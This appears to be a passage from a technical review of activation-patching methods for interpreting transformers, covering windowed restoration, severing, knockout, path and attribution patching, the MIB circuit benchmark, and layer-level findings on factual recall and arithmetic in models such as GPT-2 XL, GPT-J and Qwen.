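Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to nonlinearity in the rest of the network rather than at the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04), so correcting for the component's own nonlinearity made the estimates worse. The leading error term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H \delta$, grows with the square of the change. The estimate is therefore probably worse for a whole residual state than for a single sublayer output, since the state usually differs more between the runs.

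In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in a GPT-2 example that four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's error, and that errors on a single prompt tended to share a sign. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that, at most of the internal sites tested, gradients taken at the midpoint between the two runs gave estimates closer to the true effect than gradients taken at the starting point.

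### Restoring a window of layers

Meng and colleagues found that restoring one MLP or attention output at a time had "generally negligible effects" on factual prompts. They therefore restored the outputs of ten adjacent layers at once, from four layers before the plotted layer to five after it. This tests whether those outputs together are enough to recover the answer.

A point plotted at layer 17 thus covers layers 13 to 22. If one layer produced the whole effect, the curve would show a plateau ten layers wide, which a reader could easily mistake for a process spread over ten layers.

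Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of patching MLP outputs across a window of layers in GPT-2 XL with the sum of the effects of patching each layer alone. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak window effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the sum. They suggest two nonlinear explanations: patching a window may stop corrupted information from flowing through those layers, or several layers may jointly provide a boost that none provides alone.

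Those explanations are plausible, but such a gap can occur without nonlinearity. In the toy network, restoring layer 2's attention output and layer 3's MLP output together gives 100%, although their separate effects add up to only 50%. After the attention patch, layer 3's MLP already computes its clean output, so restoring that output as well changes nothing. Separate effects can also add up to more than the joint effect. Restoring layer 1's MLP output and layer 2's attention output together gives 100%, while their separate effects add up to 167%.

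Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and using windows only when the individual effects are small. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which patches windows of token states in models that read bar charts, treats a larger window effect as accumulated recovery, not as evidence that every layer in the window does the same thing. This interpretation is sensible for sublayer windows too.

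### Severing

Severing tests whether the effect of a clean state depends on particular sublayers after it. Meng and colleagues' version for MLPs works as follows:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store the MLP outputs at one token.
2. Run it again, inserting the clean residual state at that token after layer $l$.
3. In the later layers, hold that token's MLP outputs at the stored corrupted values, so they cannot respond to the clean state.
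4. Compare the result with the same patch when the MLPs are free to respond.

In the toy network, inserting the clean subject state at the start normally restores 100% of the effect. With layer 1's MLP frozen, attention copies 1 instead of 3 and the output is 2/3, which restores only 33%. The other 67% depends on the MLP. If the clean state is inserted after layer 1, freezing that MLP has no effect because the state already includes its contribution.

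Severing attention is easy to misread because freezing attention outputs at the subject token blocks only what attention writes to that token. Later positions can still read from it. In the toy network, severing attention at the subject position does not change the effect, even though the signal can leave that position only through attention at the final position.

This may explain a conflict that Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) reported in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, restoring early attention outputs at the subject's last token had a large effect, but severing the attention layer where the effect was most concentrated reduced the average indirect effect by only 8.25%. Severing the corresponding MLP layer reduced it by 83.55%. Choe and colleagues conclude that severing does not suppress attention properly, because information can take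 other routes.

A simpler possibility is that both results are correct because the experiments measure different things. When a researcher restores only the last subject token, the earlier subject tokens stay corrupted. The output of attention that draws on those tokens is largely corrupted even without freezing, so freezing it removes little. A restored attention output, by contrast, contains information gathered from clean tokens.

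Choe and colleagues put more trust in a knockout experiment, in which early attention did matter. But that experiment set outputs to zero instead of their corrupted values, covered five layers at a time, and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens related to the subject rather than measuring the answer's probability. Because so much changed at once, we can't tell from it why severing gave a different result.

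### Knockout

In a knockout, researchers set a sublayer's output to zero. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, did this at the subject's last token for ten layers at a time. They then measured how many subject-related words they could read from a later layer's state at the same token, rather than the effect on the final answer. A knockout can therefore test what a sublayer contributes to an intermediate representation.

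They also used a narrower version called attention knockout. To stop position $r$ from reading position $c$ in chosen layers, they add $-\infty$ to the corresponding attention scores before the softmax, which makes the attention weights exactly zero. If the prediction then fails, it depended on information passing directly from $c$ to $r$ in those layers. Knockout therefore tests where information moves, whereas restoring a state tests where information sufficient for the answer is present.

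Zeroing an output is as imprecise as any other ablation, and later layers may compensate for the loss. With attention knockout, the softmax redistributes the blocked attention over the remaining tokens, so the reading position receives more from them as well as less from the blocked token. Information may also have moved to a third position in an earlier layer and reach its destination from there. Geva and colleagues reduced this leakage by blocking attention in several adjacent layers, but this located the effect less precisely.

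In the toy network, zeroing each output in the clean run gives the same three numbers as restoring it in the corrupted run. The numbers match only because the network is linear and all its corrupted values are zero.

### Path patching

All the patches so far let a change spread to everything downstream. Path patching restricts the change to chosen routes. Heimersheim and Nanda give a case where this is necessary. Component A might affect the output only through B, or it might affect the output directly while B reads A and amplifies or dampens the signal. Ordinary patches of A and B cannot distinguish these two structures.

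The toy network has the second structure. If the final state receives the clean attention output of layer 2 but layer 3's MLP still receives the corrupted one, the output is 3, or 150%. If only the MLP receives the clean attention output, the output is −1, or −50%. These two effects sum to the 100% effect of the ordinary patch.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalize this to any set of paths. Take a residual network with two sublayers, $f_0$ and $f_1$. Its output is $f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$. Giving every occurrence of the input its own label yields

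$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Each labelled input now belongs to exactly one path. A researcher tests whether $f_1$ uses the output of $f_0$ by changing only $x_3$. The number of paths in such a network doubles with every added sublayer, so researchers test sets of paths they already suspect matter.

The method can show that a simple explanation is incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied two attention heads that continue repeated text in a small attention-only model. A hypothesis with a short list of routes into those heads explained 28.2% of their effect on the model's loss. Adding some routes through the first layer raised this to 48.6%.

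Whether a path counts as "direct" depends on which components are frozen. The original procedure, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), froze the intermediate attention heads but let MLPs and normalization layers recompute, so a direct effect in that sense may have passed through several MLPs. The first-order relation also works for paths, and *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies it to the connections between components.

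### Direct contributions

The most restricted path leads from a sublayer output straight to the logits. Measuring it takes no intervention. The model computes the logit of token $k$ by normalizing the last residual state and taking its dot product with that token's column of the output matrix, $W_U[k]$. If normalization only multiplies the state by a fixed number $s$, the logit is a sum (leaving out any constant):

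$$\mathrm{logit}_k \approx s\, W_U[k] \cdot h_T^{(0)} + s \sum_{l=1}^{L} W_U[k] \cdot \left( a_T^{(l)} + m_T^{(l)} \right)$$

Each term is one direct contribution. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses the same formula for single attention heads. To explain a choice between two answers, as in *For What Reason?* (2026), a researcher replaces $W_U[k]$ with the difference between the columns for the two answer tokens.

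Unlike patching effects, direct contributions sum to the total effect. In the toy network, layer 2's attention contributes 3 and layer 3's MLP contributes −1, for a total of 2. Layer 1's MLP has a direct contribution of zero because it writes the relevant signal at the subject position, while the output depends directly only on the final position. Direct contributions therefore identify the sublayers that write the answer but can entirely miss those that compute it.

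Selecting components by direct contribution can also include too many. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that fit formulas to data, found that this method produced larger circuits than patching did, with many unnecessary components. One sublayer may raise an answer's score and a later one may lower it again.

The fixed scale $s$ is an assumption too. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, trained models with 4,051 parameters to infer a hidden cause from its effects. In these models the final normalization did part of the inference, turning a categorical belief into an approximate probability. A sum with a fixed scale would hide that step. The problem may be smaller in large models.

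Some researchers apply the output matrix to a sublayer output in the middle of the network and look at the highest-scoring words. Geva and colleagues do this but caution that these words only approximate what the vector encodes, especially in early layers. Later sublayers may use directions that don't correspond to any word.

### When the architecture changes the unit

What patching an attention output measures depends on whether the model runs its attention and MLP sublayers in sequence or in parallel. In GPT-2 they run in sequence, so restoring an attention output also changes the MLP output of the same layer, and the measured effect includes the effect of that change. In GPT-J, which Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) studied in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, they run in parallel, so the patch doesn't change the MLP output of the same layer.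 To first order, the effects of restoring $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$ at one position then add up to the effect of restoring both, which need not hold in GPT-2. A larger attention effect in a sequential model than in a parallel one may partly reflect this architectural difference.

Some models, including Gemma 2, normalize a sublayer's output before adding it to the stream, so a researcher can patch either the raw output or the normalized one. If the whole vector comes from another run, both choices give the same result, because normalization is a fixed function of that vector. They can differ for a mean ablation, because averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a short vector, and normalizing that average stretches it back to full length. Measuring a sublayer's direct contribution requires the normalized output, since that is what the model adds to the stream.

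Mixture-of-experts layers complicate matters further. The MLP output is a weighted sum over the experts that the layer selects for its input $u$:

$$m = \sum_{e \in S(u)} p_e(u)\, E_e(u)$$

Here $S(u)$ is the set of selected experts, $E_e(u)$ is the output of expert $e$ and $p_e(u)$ is its weight. Restoring $m$ as a whole restores both the choice of experts and what those experts computed. Researchers could separate the two effects by forcing the clean selection while leaving the input corrupted. Single experts are awkward mediators to patch because an expert that ran on the clean prompt may not have run on the corrupted one, which leaves no value to replace.

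Routing also weakens the first-order relation. A patch earlier in the network can push $u$ across a boundary where the layer swaps one expert for another. The gradient accounts for small changes in the weights of the experts already selected, but not for the swap, so the first-order estimate can be badly wrong for a patch that mainly changes the routing.

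## How many interventions an exhaustive search needs

Each exact patch requires a run of the model, so the compute a search needs depends mainly on the number of candidates. For example, GPT-2 XL, which Meng and colleagues studied in their work on factual recall, has 48 layers, 25 attention heads per layer and a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions.

### Counting the candidates

Patching a whole layer at every position reveals nothing about the next token, so a useful search has to patch positions separately. The table is for 100-token prompts, and its GPU times are rough estimates based on an assumed time of about 3 milliseconds per pass.

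| Unit | Number in GPT-2 XL | Passes for one pair of prompts | Passes for 100 pairs | GPU time for 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer (residual state) | 48 | 4,800 | 480,000 | 24 minutes |
| Sublayer output | 96 | 9,600 | 960,000 | 48 minutes |
| Attention head | 1,200 | 120,000 | 12 million | 10 hours |
| Residual dimension | 76,800 | 7.68 million | 768 million | 27 days |
| Hidden MLP neuron | 307,200 | 30.7 million | 3.07 billion | 107 days |

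Researchers can skip positions before the first changed token, since these always score zero. They can also reuse stored results for the layers before a patch. For example, a patch after layer 30 leaves the first 30 layers unchanged. Larger models don't necessarily have more coarse candidates. Llama 3.1 8B has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, but it has 32 layers and GPT-2 XL has 48.

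According to the survey by Mueller and colleagues, an exhaustive search of a model with $\ell$ layers of width $d$ takes $O(\ell)$ passes for layers or sublayers, $O(\ell d)$ for single neurons (defined as any single dimension of a vector) and $O(2^{\ell d})$ for sets of neurons. These counts leave out token positions and prompts. For GPT-2 XL, $2^{\ell d} = 2^{76{,}800}$, which has more than 23,000 digits. The residual stream has infinitely many directions, so they can't be searched exhaustively.

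### What a complete search provides

An exhaustive search doesn't require training a component such as a probe, so it avoids the randomness and compute that training involves. According to the survey, training one sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a vector into many rarely active features, can take more than a day on one GPU, even for a model with under a billion parameters.

An exhaustive search also needs no hypothesis about where or how the model performs a task. Every layer gets a score, so a researcher who expects an effect in the middle layers will still see any effect near the end. But the result is complete only for the chosen prompts, output measure and type of unit. For example, a search over sublayer outputs can't show which direction within an output mattered.

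Testing units one at a time misses joint effects. GPT-2 XL's 96 sublayer outputs have $2^{96}$ subsets, or about $7.9 \times 10^{28}$. At a million subsets per second, testing them all would take about 2.5 quadrillion years.

Restricted searches are feasible. If each patch covers all positions at once, there are 4,560 pairs of sublayer outputs and, for each type of sublayer, 1,176 windows of adjacent layers of any length. A greedy search that picks ten of the 96 outputs, each time adding the one that helps most, takes 915 runs. But it may miss two outputs that work only together, because neither helps when patched alone.

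### Attribution patching

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the gradient estimate from the previous section to make the amount of computation almost independent of the number of candidates. One clean run and one corrupted run supply the internal vectors, and a single backward pass through the corrupted run gives the gradient at every site. Each site's estimate then requires only a dot product.

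Attribution patching uses two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. Patching every head of GPT-2 XL separately at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, so Nanda calculates a speedup of about 30,000 times. The same calculation gives a speedup of 2,400 times for sublayer outputs and 1,200 times for residual states. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* uses the same three passes to score every connection between components.

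Because the formula is linear, an attention sublayer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. Scores don't add up this way across layers, because a later head's output may depend on an earlier one's.

### Where the estimate breaks down

Nanda compared the estimates with the effects of real patches on GPT-2 small. The estimates were poor for residual states and the first layer's MLP output, but good for the other sublayer outputs and for attention heads. He attributes the difference to layer normalization, which makes the effect of a change depend on its size relative to the rest of the stream.

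For example, suppose a state has two entries and the output is the second entry divided by the vector's length. At $(1, 0)$, the gradient with respect to the second entry is 1. Adding 0.1 to that entry changes the output by 0.0995, and the gradient estimate is 0.1. Adding 3 changes the output by 0.949, but the estimate is 3. If the state starts at $(30, 0)$ instead, the estimate for adding 3 is accurate to within 1%, because the change is small relative to the vector's length. A late sublayer usually adds to a stream vector that is already long, whereas the first MLP adds to a short one. Patching a residual state replaces the entire stream at that position, so the change can be large relative to the stream.

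Nanda suggests a further reason for the first MLP. In GPT-2 small, it seems to act as an extension of the token embedding, and the points on a straight line between two discrete tokens may not be meaningful.

Zhang and Wang measured the error in the estimated effects of the five components with the largest true effects, mostly attention heads, as a share of the range of true effects. The error was 15% to 22% for indirect-object identification, the task of predicting which of two people receives an object, and 42% to 69% for factual prompts. These results aren't directly comparable because they swapped names in the first task and inserted random tokens in the second. Errors of this size can change which components a researcher investigates. One head in GPT-2 small ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimate, so a shortlist of the top 20 estimates would have missed it.

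Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging gradients at several points between the corrupted value $v_*$ and the clean value:

$$\mathrm{IE} \approx \Delta v \cdot \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{k=1}^{Z} \nabla_v M\!\left(v_* + \tfrac{k - 1/2}{Z}\, \Delta v\right)$$

With five points ($Z = 5$), the example that gave an estimate of 3 now gives 0.949, which matches the true value to three decimals. The number of passes depends on what the researcher interpolates. Interpolating the input embeddings from one prompt to the other gives estimates for every site in $O(Z)$ passes. Interpolating the internal vectors layer by layer takes $O(ZL)$ passes, where $L$ is the number of layers.

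Interpolating each head separately takes far more compute. Zhang and Wang put it at about 25 GPU-days per task for models of 8 billion parameters or more, with ten steps per head. Their second-order correction takes less, and it reduced the error on indirect-object identification in Llama 3.1 8B from 19.8% to 8.4%. But it needs a forward pass and two backward passes per head, while patching the head needs one forward pass and leaves no approximation error. Patching therefore seems better for a head that a researcher has already picked out.

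Zhang and colleagues patch a small sample of components exactly, take the median error of the estimates for that sample, and shift all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. They use the rest of the budget to patch the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma 2 9B, with 256 exact patches per layer, this lowered the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time to patch only the components with the largest estimates. Corrections learned from other prompts were less reliable, and for one model on indirect-object identification, they raised the error of the average effects by 52%.

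### Do cheap gradients weaken the case for coarse units?

If gradient methods can score every neuron in a few passes, there is less reason to settle for layers just because there are only 48 of them. The survey estimates that these methods take $O(1)$ passes for layers and neurons alike.

The gradient estimate is least reliable for residual states, which also need the fewest interventions to test exactly. A search can therefore use exact patches for layers and sublayers, and gradient estimates for finer units. The exact results also help check the gradient estimates. If patching an attention output has a large effect but the estimated scores of its heads sum to nearly zero, either the estimates are wrong or the heads interact.

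Kramár and colleagues propose another check, for components that the estimates wrongly score as unimportant. They set aside the components with high scores, patch random subsets of the rest, and use the results to statistically bound the size of any effect the estimates missed. This takes much less computation than patching every component.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

A component's individual score is a poor guide to how well a selected group of components reproduces the model's behaviour. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests this directly. One track of the benchmark concerns variables inside a vector, and the other evaluates circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections.

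Each node in these circuits is an attention head or a whole MLP, and each edge connects one node to another. The tasks are indirect-object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

To test a circuit $C$, the benchmark replaces everything outside it with values from a counterfactual prompt. Let $m$ be the logit difference, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything replaced. Faithfulness is then

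$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. To avoid picking one circuit size, the benchmark builds circuits $C_k$ containing a fraction $k$ of all edges, from 0.1% to 100%, and computes a distance score:

$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left| 1 - f(C_k) \right| dk$$

Lower is better. The table gives some of the scores.

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, indirect object | Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | Llama 3.1 8B, easy ARC |
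|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodes, attribution patching | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Nodes, integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Edges, attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Edges, integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Edges, exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |

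Node-level circuits did much worse than edge-level ones. On the easy science questions, they were barely better than random in Llama, but in Gemma 2 2B they scored 0.33 and 0.28, against 0.68 for random edges. Mueller and colleagues think this is probably because the benchmark counts all of a node's outgoing edges as part of the circuit, so each node adds many edges.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and 32,491 edges if a head's query, key and value inputs count as separate destinations. A head in the first layer can send information to 396 inputs of later heads, 12 MLPs and the final output, for a total of 409 edges. That is 1.26% of the network's edges, so a circuit limited to 1% could not include them all. Coarser units would be at an even greater disadvantage under such a limit, since the first layer's whole attention sublayer would take up 15% of the edges.

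The disadvantage of including whole nodes probably doesn't explain the entire gap. If faithfulness stays between 0 and 2, circuits with up to 10% of the edges can add at most 0.10 to the distance score, so most of GPT-2's 0.38 must come from larger circuits, which have room for many nodes. Poor estimates are probably part of the problem, since integrated gradients reduced the score to 0.27. The comparison doesn't include nodes chosen by exact patching, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from bad estimates and how much from including whole nodes.

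Exact patching of edges did best on GPT-2 but far worse than the gradient methods on Qwen. On a small model built to contain a known circuit, it did worse than chance at ranking the true edges above the others (0.28, where random scores got 0.44 and higher is better). Mueller and colleagues point out that they used fewer examples because the method is slow, and that testing edges one by one may not predict what happens when many are replaced together. But accounting for joint effects didn't guarantee a better circuit either. A method that learns which edges to keep by considering many at once matched the best gradient methods on GPT-2 but did worse on multiple-choice questions with Qwen (0.20 against 0.05, where lower is better).

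### Later results

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team combined the scores of several edge-level methods. Another removed edges whose effects changed sign across data samples and chose the final set by integer optimization instead of greedily. The third scored entire paths from the input to the output.

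Several entries reached a distance score of 0.02 on indirect-object identification in GPT-2, slightly better than the gradient methods' 0.03 and the same as exact edge patching. But success on one model often didn't carry over to another. The path method scored 0.02 on this task in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen. The sign-filtering method scored 0.01 on the task in Qwen but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama, where plain edge attribution patching scored 0.09. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner and did not compare running times.

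Their results include an exception to the poor record of node-level circuits. The benchmark's second score, the area under the faithfulness curve, rewards circuits for favouring the right answer, even when they favour it more strongly than the full model does. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, node-level integrated gradients scored 1.87 and the best edge-level method scored 1.22. Whole nodes may therefore be adequate for finding parts of a model that promote an answer, even when they reproduce its overall behaviour poorly. No method in either comparison used residual states or whole attention sublayers as nodes, so the evidence for those units is indirect.

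## What layer-level patching found about factual recall and arithmetic

Patching layers and sublayers one by one has shown in detail where models process prompts that contain statements of fact or short sums. In GPT-2 XL, the information needed for a fact builds up at the subject's name, while in GPT-J the result of a sum appears at the last token of the prompt. The evidence for both locations is fairly good, but there is less evidence about what the sublayers there compute.

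### Causal tracing of facts

Meng and colleagues began this line of work with causal tracing. They collected 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, such as one placing the Space Needle in Seattle. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, drawing ten noise samples per statement, and then restored clean vectors at one location at a time. The noise lowered the correct token's average probability from 27.0% to 8.47%, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

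| Restored vectors | Location | Average indirect effect | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One residual state | Layer 15, last subject token | 8.7 points | 47% |
| Ten adjacent MLP outputs | Around layer 17, last subject token | 6.6 points | 35% |
| Ten adjacent attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 points | 9% |
| Ten adjacent attention outputs | Around layer 32, last token of the prompt | About 8 points | 43% |

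(The paper's appendix puts the probability after restoring the layer-15 state at 15.0%, which would mean an effect of about 6.5 points instead of 8.7. It gives the same 15.0% for the MLP outputs, where it fits, so the first figure is probably a slip.)

The strong effect at the end of the prompt was expected, since the model's prediction is computed from that position. The early site was the new finding, because the architecture guarantees that the subject's tokens matter in early layers but doesn't require the effect to peak at the last subject token or a third of the way through the network.

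Individual facts vary a good deal around these averages. When Meng and colleagues picked the best window of MLP outputs for each statement separately, the probability rose to 23.6%, or about four-fifths of the total effect. The location of the best window often differs between facts. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, "Electric" hardly mattered. In one low-confidence case, no window inside the subject's name had much effect, and the model seemed to use the word "performing" to predict that a musician played the piano.

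To test whether the MLPs were responsible for this effect, they froze the MLP outputs at the subject token at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention outputs did not produce this difference between layers. They inferred that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add stored properties of it to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers then copies the accumulated information to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

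The severing result supports the first half of this explanation but doesn't show what the MLPs add. One MLP might turn the tokens of "Space Needle" into a representation of a particular tower, and another might retrieve "Seattle". Freezing either one would stop an early clean state from restoring the answer. The experiment therefore shows that MLP computation at this token is necessary for the effect, but not that the fact is stored there.

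Meng and colleagues found a similar early site in GPT-2 Medium and Large, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although the peak layers differed and early attention was more prominent in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. The pattern also held when they used other noise distributions and when they corrupted an extra token after the subject. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites in four models, some of which don't generate text from left to right.

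### Enrichment and extraction

Geva and colleagues left the prompts intact and removed parts of the computation. For each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they used about 1,200 factual queries that the model answered correctly. In their account, the model first enriches the subject's representation, then passes information about the relation to the last token, and finally extracts the requested attribute.

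For the first step, they converted the state at the last subject token into vocabulary scores and took the top 50 words. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". After removing common words, they measured the share of the 50 that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2 XL, it was 4.1%. Zeroing early MLP outputs at the subject token cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

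In attention knockout experiments on the transfer, preventing the last token from reading the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Preventing it from reading the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, and the critical layers were earlier. The critical layers came in the same order when the relation preceded the subject in the prompt.

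To study extraction, Geva and colleagues checked whether the top word of a sublayer output at the last token matched the model's final answer. At least one attention output matched in 68.2% of queries, while at least one MLP output matched in 31.3%. The answer's average rank in the subject's state was about 1,000, so attention did more than copy the top-ranked word. When they fed the attention sublayers an early version of the subject's state instead of the enriched one, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%.

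Part of this account follows from causal masking. In "Beats Music is owned by", no information from "is owned by" can reach the subject's tokens, so nothing computed there can depend on which fact the prompt asks for. An MLP at "Music" can supply general information about the company, but the model has to select "Apple" later. This is consistent with MLPs recalling several properties of a subject, but it gives attention a larger role than copying. Geva and colleagues found that in 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL, an attention head's weights directly linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer, so some of the stored facts may be in the attention weights.

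The evidence for which routes information takes is stronger than the evidence for what information they carry, because knockout measures how the answer changes when a route is blocked. The 88% figure measures a loss of related words in an intermediate state, and a model might answer correctly without most of those words. Similarly, an attention output whose top word is "Apple" may not cause the model to answer "Apple".

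### How much the method shapes the map

Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment on 145 pairs of factual prompts. When they corrupted the subject with noise and restored MLPs in windows of five layers, they found a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL. When they replaced the subject with a different one instead of adding noise, the peak no longer stood out. Restoring one MLP at a time gave at most a weak peak with either kind of corruption. The MLP evidence for a concentrated middle-layer site therefore depends heavily on using noise and windows together.

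The choice of output measure also affects which tokens look important. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided the total by the effects at the subject's middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A ratio below 1 means that the middle tokens had the larger total effect. The measures probably differ partly because probability exaggerates large effects when the starting probability is low. From a starting probability of 1%, adding 1 to the answer's logit raises its probability by about 1.7 points, but adding 3 raises it by about 16 points, more than nine times as much.

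These results weaken the claim that recall happens at the last subject token in a narrow band of MLPs. A broad contribution from many layers and several of the subject's tokens fits the logit-difference results at least as well. The results don't refute the last-token account, however, because the single residual state at layer 15 has a strong effect without any window, and attention knockout doesn't require noise.

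### Qwen and the disagreement between tests

Choe and colleagues ran similar experiments on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts in the main tests. Restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token had large effects in the early layers of GPT and Llama models. Early attention outputs had unusually large effects in Qwen models and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen. The severing tests gave different results. The last two columns of the table show how much the average indirect effect fell when Choe and colleagues severed the attention or MLP layer where effects were most concentrated.

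| Model | Main early effect in restoration | Drop after severing attention | Drop after severing the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MLP | 31.32% | 69.52% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MLP | 10.82% | 89.40% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Attention | 8.25% | 83.55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Attention | −0.14% | 83.60% |

Severing attention had the least effect in the two models where restoring it had seemed to matter most. Choe and colleagues attribute this to alternative paths around the frozen attention layer. They trust their knockout results more, which showed that early attention played a large role in the Qwen-based models in their main tests.

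If this account is right, severing understates attention's contribution in every model, so the small drop in Qwen would not be evidence against the restoration result. But the account doesn't explain why severing attention had a substantial effect in GPT-2 XL and almost none in the DeepSeek model.

Knockout is also a questionable tiebreaker, because it disagrees with restoration outside the Qwen family as well. In Llama 3.2 3B, restoration showed no clear role for attention at the last subject token, but knocking out early attention clearly reduced the number of subject-related words. If we accept the knockout result for Qwen, we should also put Llama 3.2 3B in the attention group, and the models would no longer divide cleanly by family. Knockout gave inconsistent results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen.

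An earlier section offered the simpler explanation that attention at the last subject token still reads corrupted tokens from earlier in the name. This can't fully explain the results in the Qwen-based models, where early attention still stood out when Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration test with 100 single-token subjects. These subjects have no earlier name tokens to read, so the effect of restoring the attention output must come from something else, most likely information that the token reads from its own state.

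Choe and colleagues report only restoration for prompts with these one-token subjects. Severing would help decide between the explanations. Restoring the subject's state at an early layer would give attention entirely clean input, so freezing attention's output should do serious damage if early attention is necessary. If the damage were small, the other sublayers could probably work without early attention.

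They also looked for an architectural cause but found none. MLP width, number of attention heads, attention type and vocabulary size each failed to separate the models correctly. *ACE* (2025) complicates the picture because its attribution scores place recall activity in deeper layers in Qwen3-8B than in GPT-J, though it studies a newer Qwen model and uses a different measure. A special role for early attention in Qwen is plausible, but the evidence depends on which test one trusts.

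The role of the subject token also depends on where the fact comes from. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) tested two Qwen models on facts supplied in the prompt, such as the name of someone's dog. Patching the question's subject token recovered none of the change in the answer at any depth, but patching the token that held the name recovered all of it until the late layers. When the prompt contains the answer, these models apparently read it from there instead of assembling it at the subject token.

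### Arithmetic

Stolfo and colleagues applied sublayer patching to questions such as "What is the product of 11 and 17?", mainly in GPT-J. They used six templates for each of the four basic operations and 50 pairs of prompts per template, with two worked examples before each question. The prompts in a pair differed only in their numbers. They inserted one MLP or attention output from the run on the first prompt into the run on the second, at each token and layer.

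Let $r$ be the answer to the first prompt and $r'$ the answer to the second. Write $\mathbb{P}_*$ for probabilities in the unpatched second run and $\mathbb{P}_z$ for probabilities after patching sublayer output $z$. Their measure of the indirect effect averages the relative rise in the probability of $r$ and the relative fall in that of $r'$, which simplifies to

$$\mathrm{IE}(z) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\mathbb{P}_z(r)}{\mathbb{P}_*(r)} + \frac{\mathbb{P}_*(r')}{\mathbb{P}_z(r')}\right] - 1$$

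Effects were large in the first MLP at the tokens of the two numbers, in attention at the last token in layers 11 to 18, and in MLPs at the last token around layer 20. The first effect was expected because the number tokens differed between the prompts. The other two suggested that attention moves information about the numbers to the last token and that later MLPs then produce the result.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this with pairs of prompts that had different numbers but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Swapping a sublayer's output between these prompts should have an effect if the output carries the numbers, but not if it carries only the result. The effect of the late MLPs fell sharply, and the largest MLP effects moved from layers 19–20 to layers 14–18. The attention effects still peaked in nearly the same layers.

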